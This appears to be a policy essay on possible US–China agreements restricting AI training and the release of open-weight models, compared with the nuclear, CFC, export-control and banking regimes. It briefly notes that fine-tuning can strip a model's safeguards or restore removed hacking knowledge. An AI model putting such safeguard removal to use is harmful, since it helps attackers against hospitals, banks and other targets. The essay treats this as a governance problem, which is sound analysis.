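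Webster (2026) says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly also stop a company from publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters), "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in Kimi K3 and other recent releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change them.

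In June and July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-tier system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

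On 16 October China's government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. It would ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft also covers installing models abroad if they contain restricted technology. It does not cover access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model over the internet without receiving a copy, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

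Under the Chinese draft, Alibaba could serve a Brazilian company from its own machines but might need permission to install a restricted model on the company's machines. The American letter in June restricted both. The Chinese distinction makes sense for an agreement about misuse, because a developer can cut off an API customer but can't take back a copy of the model.

China's draft export controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). It is unclear whether publishing the weights of a new model would need a licence. If not, a company could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights.

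### After a developer publishes the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A model with a trillion parameters is a file of about two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can copy in about four and a half hours. An order issued the next morning to withdraw the model would come too late. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples.

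A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

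If the two governments had banned the publication of any model that scored above 60 per cent on that test, Moonshot could have published the earlier model but not K3.1 Pro, even after removing the material. Removing it still makes the model somewhat less useful to an unskilled attacker, but a skilled one could collect similar material and add it back by fine-tuning the model.

The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in late October, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could simply have ordered it not to. The United States could have attached conditions to the American chips that Mistral uses, but only before the chips were sold. The European Commission has more direct power, because the EU's AI Act lets it require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. A US–China release rule would therefore need help from the EU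 or France to cover Mistral, and that help would have to come before the weights were published.

Governments still have some control over the people who use a published model, because many businesses rent the necessary hardware from hosting companies, which governments can regulate. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the Trump administration had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The administration had also considered putting Chinese developers on its export blacklist.

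Developers can also influence large hosts through licence terms. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot, and indirectly the Chinese government, some say over how a big American cloud company offers the model, but not over a person who runs it privately and ignores the licence.

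American law may also protect the publication of model weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, says recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects. Sharma adds that a ban on downloads may be unlawful, and that Congress has so far restricted Chinese models only in the government's own purchasing. The US government could therefore agree to a release rule that its courts later strike down, though this is much less likely in China.

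### Whether the two could agree on release rules

The leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models, so a ban on publishing powerful weights would cost them little and would remove some cheap competitors. Chinese developers would lose more. Sharma writes that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract cloud customers. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released K3. Openness also helps Chinese companies that are short of chips, because users who run a model on their own hardware don't need the developer's. Beijing might reasonably suspect that an American proposal for a ban was meant to protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices.

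American businesses are divided as well. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. But Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, had already signed a letter against broad restrictions on them, along with Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations.

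The administration has so far favored open models. Its framework for reviewing new models says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, Axios reported. An article in Tech Policy Press opposed a ban on open models but argued that their developers should have to reduce risks as other developers do.

That position could be the basis for a narrow rule. Both governments would test each new model for abilities such as hacking before its developer could publish the weights, and would block the release of any model above an agreed level. China could accept this for its own protection, since foreign hackers can use a Chinese open model to attack Chinese hospitals and banks.

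Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, but he expects each country to act for its own security and learn from the other's methods. He also warns against loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. That worry is fair, but ruling out the trade would remove the most obvious way to compensate China for its larger commercial loss.

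Delaying the release of model weights would cost Chinese companies less than banning it. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model on 16 July, and waited 12 days with K3.1 Pro. The two governments could lengthen the wait to six months for models above the agreed level. Moonshot could sell access in the meantime, and defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. But the weights would still come out, and some software would still be unrepaired.

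Either rule would help developers in other countries. Many businesses want a copy of a model that no foreign supplier can switch off, especially after what happened to Fable. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, those customers would turn to Mistral or to a South Korean developer. Outsiders could gain more by ignoring a stricter rule. But few of them can build a model above a high limit, so the two governments could start by negotiating with France and South Korea.

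### Whether companies would move

A developer that dislikes the rules could try to move to a country outside the agreement. The largest developers would find this hard because they need huge numbers of chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. An American company that moved to a non-party would escape some American rules but face any chip embargo. It might also need a licence to take its model weights with it. Its investors and many of its customers would still be in the United States, where the government could punish them for dealing with it.

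China has shown that it will pursue companies that leave. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the deal. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other relocated start-ups had broken export-control laws, according to The Straits Times. In July, officials were considering new limits on who could fund Chinese AI companies. A founder thinking of leaving now has to consider whether a foreign buyer could complete a purchase.

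Small groups are harder for an agreement to reach. A team as small as the one that built Motif 3 in South Korea could leave a large laboratory, find an investor in the Gulf and start again with chips already there. The team would not need to take any files, because much of what a good researcher knows is in their head.

Controls can also drive researchers abroad. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models they worked on, although the department exempted them for Mythos two weeks later. Another such ban might lead some of them to join a developer in Paris or Seoul. The United States and China could lower that risk by restricting the release of dangerous models while leaving researchers free to use them at work.

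### Keeping dangerous models from criminals

An agreement built on Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors would target criminal groups. The two governments would have to restrain the companies that might supply them, knowingly or not.

Such a group is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it could use a hosted one under a false name. Developers already watch for this. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, and it suspects that no developer can yet prevent all such attempts. Governments could require identity checks for the most dangerous uses and have developers warn one another about suspicious accounts. This would require little from third states, because the models run on machines that American and Chinese companies control.

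A group could also steal the weights or buy them from a thief. Washington and Beijing both want to prevent this. But American officials accuse Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones without permission, and Chinese officials fear that Washington will use Mythos to attack China. The two governments are therefore unlikely to show each other how their developers guard their weights, though they could agree on minimum security standards and report thefts.

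Downloading is the easiest to control. A release rule would stop new downloads of American and Chinese models above the limit, but only until a developer in another country published one as good. Other governments might be more willing to help prevent that than to limit training. A cap on training would require France to give up Mistral's chance of catching up. A limit on publishing models that are very good at hacking would still let Mistral sell access to them, and it would also protect French banks and hospitals.

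The two governments would also have to agree on who counts as a non-state actor. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking for China's police and intelligence services. According to the prosecutors, the hackers also worked on their own initiative and sold stolen data. If each government exempted its own contractors, such hackers could legally obtain the most dangerous models and then use them for private crimes.

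## How earlier agreements between a few states treated outsiders

In August 1967, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They were rivals with thousands of warheads, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The treaty is the closest precedent for a US–China agreement on AI, because two competing powers wrote rules that mainly restrained others.

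### Two rivals restrain their allies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Governments without nuclear weapons won some changes to the drafts, including an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

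France and China could have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear powers, but they stayed out until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. About 190 countries belong to the treaty today.

The two superpowers did more than write a text. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes how they combined the treaty with private bribes and threats. In his model, a country gives up the bomb if:

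a + d ≥ z − c

Here a is the reward for joining the treaty, d is the penalty for staying out, c is the cost of building weapons, and z is how much a country would lose if a rival had the bomb and it did not. Mexico had no dangerous neighbour, so its z was low and the treaty's ordinary benefits were enough for it to join.

Suppose those benefits are worth 2 to every country. A country for which z − c is 5 needs another 3, and the superpowers give up less by offering it that 3 privately than by raising everyone's reward to 5. If z − c is 20 for a country, the superpowers may prefer to leave it out and punish it.

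In the 1970s, the United States needed a private deal to persuade South Korea not to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. It threatened to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its forces in the country, and South Korea gave up the plant. The threat was serious partly because, according to Verdier, the superpowers had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977.

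Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some states, and could manage this only because most others complied willingly. The United States and China would probably face the same limit. They could put heavy pressure on two or three countries with strong AI developers, but not on dozens at once.

Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In a discussion published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight than Coe and Vaynman to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals. Whatever the main reason, each superpower had its own allies to restrain. With AI, the strongest outside developers are mostly in countries friendly to the United States, so the United States would have to put most of the pressure on them, partly for China's benefit.

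### Suppliers close ranks, then make an exception

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began to coordinate their nuclear sales in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part 17 years before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that rejects a main agreement may therefore still help to enforce its export rules.

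*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that competition between suppliers helps nuclear weapons spread. A buyer with several possible sellers can play them off against one another to get weaker conditions on how it uses the technology. Great powers can prevent this by regulating the market together, but this is harder when their rivalry is intense.

By Gheorghe's count, seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. That is about one every four years, then one every eight, then one in 24. This slowdown fits her argument but probably exaggerates the effect of supplier discipline. The first seven include both superpowers, and the countries with the most skill and the strongest motives would have acquired the weapons first anyway.

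Pakistan evaded the suppliers' controls. After France backed out of selling it a plutonium plant in 1978, it relied on enriching uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts it bought from European companies.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear sales to countries that do not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India promised to admit inspectors to its civil reactors and to continue its pause in nuclear testing, but it kept its weapons. The United States had pushed for the exemption, partly because it wanted India as a partner against China. After 34 years outside, India got much of what the treaty's members get, without having to join. A country that refused a US–China agreement on AI might hope for similar treatment if the two powers fell out and one of them wanted it as a partner.

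### An embargo that leaked

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a Western group that withheld military technology, and civilian technology with military uses, from the Soviet bloc. It operated from 1949 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members. The members never signed a treaty, but they agreed in Paris on lists of goods to restrict, and each government enforced the lists on its own companies.

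*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) concludes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The US Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within about a decade.

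Members also requested thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, and some of their companies broke the rules. In the best-known violation, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

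Lind and Mastanduno also found that the list of controlled goods tended to grow, which made enforcement harder and gave members more reason to defect. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. An AI agreement could face the same problems if its members had to lower the training threshold every few years as methods improved.

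CoCom may still have slowed the Soviet Union down. A former director of the Defense Department's export-control effort estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He had an interest in believing this. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union was held back mainly by its own economy, which was bad at putting foreign technology to use. South Korea and France don't have that weakness.

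In another respect, CoCom had a harder task than a US–China embargo would. Its target was a superpower with about a thousand intelligence officers assigned to stealing technology. A country outside an AI agreement would have fewer resources and, if the agreement held, no superpower to help it. But it might not need to smuggle many chips to exceed a low training threshold.

### A ban that left China out

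In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with inspectors from each side checking the other's work.

China was not a party and kept building missiles of this kind. In 2007 the United States and Russia called on other countries to accept the ban, but they offered little in return and China did not join. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

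President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and complained about both Russia and China. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile with a range the treaty had forbidden.

China's missiles were only part of the reason the United States withdrew. Its formal ground was a Russian missile that it said broke the treaty. Russia denied this. Nobody can know whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had complied and China had kept building missiles.

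Those who favour a two-country deal can point out that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted 31 years without China as a member. It removed missiles that threatened Europe, which was both sides' main concern in 1987. It also let both sides keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so the United States could respond to China without leaving the treaty. A cap on AI training would give its members fewer ways to respond to outsiders. If a South Korean model overtook theirs, they could not train a better one without breaking the cap.

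### A trade ban that won members

The Montreal Protocol was much more successful at bringing in outsiders. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every state had ratified it by 2009, according to the WTO.

UNEP's *Article 4*, the Montreal Protocol's section on trade with non-parties, required members to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from outsiders in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also banned imports from outsiders of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. An outsider could avoid the bans by meeting the protocol's limits and reporting its data. A similar clause in an AI agreement could let Taiwan qualify without signing, as long as the clause was not limited to states.

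The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives South Korea as perhaps the most important example of the protocol's trade bans at work. South Korean factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. The country could probably have become self-sufficient, so cutting off its supply would not have worked for long. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol allowed for a later ban on goods made with the chemicals, even if the goods contained none. South Korea joined the protocol in 1992.

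A year later the members decided such a ban was impractical, because customs officers could not detect at a reasonable cost whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. The proposal by Trager and colleagues to refuse goods made with uncertified AI would face the same problem. The threat of a ban may still have helped, since South Korea joined before the members abandoned the idea.

Trade bans alone did not persuade India and China, which insisted on money. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, starting with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply, which is partly why China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994 and India's almost tripled.

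Industry also helped. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, said it could have substitutes on the market in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. Substitutes proved cheaper and quicker to develop than expected. The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money and other incentives. According to Duncan Brack, even the negotiators later disagreed about the bans' main purpose, with some saying it was to win members and others saying it was to stop factories from moving to countries outside the agreement.

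### A rule that banks had reason to copy

Bank capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) uses an example to show why a country hesitates to require more capital when other countries do not. Two banks each have $100 in assets, but one has $5 of capital and the other $2.50. If shareholders want a 50 per cent return, the first bank must earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. American AI companies make a similar complaint about rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors.

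In the 1980s many large American banks were in trouble because Latin American governments could not repay them. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital, but the banks objected that Japanese competitors would then undercut them. On 8 January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common standard. Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (1988) notes that the American agencies postponed final action until more countries joined.

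The central banks of twelve countries published a joint proposal in December 1987 and adopted it in 1988 as the Basel accord. Banks had to hold capital worth 8 per cent of their loans, adjusted for risk. A $100 loan to a company required $8 of capital, while a $100 mortgage required $4. More than 100 countries later adopted the standard.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, attributes the spread of the banking standard to other countries mostly to market pressure. Banks lend to one another, and a bank that did not meet the standard looked risky. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, put more weight on coercion. They argue that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese to American banks and got agreement only after using its power in financial markets. Both may be right, since American pressure could explain why Japan accepted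 the standard, and concern for their banks' reputations could explain why most other countries copied it.

Simmons contrasts bank capital rules with rules against money laundering. When most countries stop accepting criminals' money, the rest can charge more to take it. The United States and its allies therefore had to apply political pressure. In 1989 they set up the Financial Action Task Force, which embarrasses uncooperative governments and urges banks to avoid their countries. Progress was slower than with bank capital.

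An AI testing or security standard might spread as the capital rule did if business customers preferred models that met it. A cap on training or a ban on publishing model weights would work more like money-laundering rules, because outsiders could win customers by ignoring it.

The Basel accord also had the side effect of giving banks a reason to lend to riskier companies. It required as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for one to a heavily indebted start-up, which paid more interest. AI developers could similarly exploit a FLOP threshold by using better methods to train models just below it. Disputes between countries, and between large and small banks, then stalled efforts to fix the Basel rule. The Montreal Protocol was easier to revise. Once its members agreed to tighten an existing limit, the change bound all of them within six months, without new ratifications.

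### What AI shares with each case

| Case | Who held the scarce input | Was there a substitute? | What did joining offer? | Could others see cheating? | Did companies gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Suppliers Group | The superpowers at first, then a group of exporters | An ally's protection could replace a bomb | Civil nuclear technology and sometimes protection | Usually, but inspectors missed some secret work | Exporters lost sales |
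| CoCom | The United States and its allies | Older or stolen technology | Nothing for the Soviet bloc, which was the target | Often only years later | Mostly not |
| INF Treaty | Nobody, since China could build its own missiles | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Little for China | Yes, though the parties disputed one missile for years | Not a factor |
| Montreal Protocol | A small number of chemical producers | Yes, and it soon became cheap | Trade, money and extra time | Mostly, through trade data and air measurements | Makers of substitutes did |
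| Basel accord | The United States and Britain, through their financial markets | Few markets could replace London and New York | A better reputation with other banks | Partly | Many banks did |

AI chips, like nuclear fuel in the early 1970s, come from a few suppliers that can refuse to sell. But several of those suppliers are American allies with their own interests, as in CoCom. The superpowers lost control of the nuclear fuel supply nine years after their treaty opened for signature. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are to ease as well.

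Complying with a ban is cheaper when there is a substitute for the banned product, as there was with new refrigerants. But a substitute for a controlled input undermines an agreement by making it easier to refuse, as Khan's centrifuges did for Pakistan. AI has more substitutes of this second kind, including Chinese chips and training methods that need fewer chips. Existing models can do some of what a forbidden model would do, but they would not satisfy a government that wants the most powerful AI.

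The United States and China could offer members chips, much as the nuclear powers offered reactors and fuel. As in the other cases, they could also offer money to poorer countries or a defence commitment to a nervous ally. South Korea gave way in the 1970s, when it needed American fuel and protection, and again in 1992, when it needed export markets. It still needs American protection and foreign customers, but Nvidia now needs South Korean memory chips, so Washington would have to be more careful with its threats.

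Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than cheating on the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than official figures could explain. A year later other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Training an AI model leaves no similar trace in the air, and governments cannot easily tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing.

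AI companies are divided over common rules, whereas CFC producers eventually were not. DuPont could sell the replacement for its banned CFCs, but a company that stopped training frontier models would have no obvious replacement to sell. A company that was already ahead might still welcome a freeze.

### How far the comparison goes

Six cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since several usually occur together. The cases are also well known, and their outcomes are already clear. Less famous cases can suggest the opposite. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for governments negotiating a plastics treaty, discusses the Montreal Protocol alongside the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which is unrelated to the bank accord. Like the protocol, the convention restricts trade with outsiders, but the United States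 has never ratified it. Members can make separate deals with non-members, so the United States loses little by staying out.

Most of these agreements also had much more time than an AI agreement might have. The Montreal Protocol took 22 years to reach every state, and France and China took 24 years to join the nuclear treaty. The bank accord spread faster, but the first twelve countries still needed 11 months to agree on a proposal, longer than South Korea's estimated lag behind the leading American models.

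Software, unlike uranium, can also be copied. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a thief who wants a second bomb has to steal more. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they have storage for, and the owner may never notice the theft. Chips are more like uranium, because inspectors can count them and nobody can copy them over the internet. The nuclear cases are therefore a better guide to controlling training than to controlling finished models.
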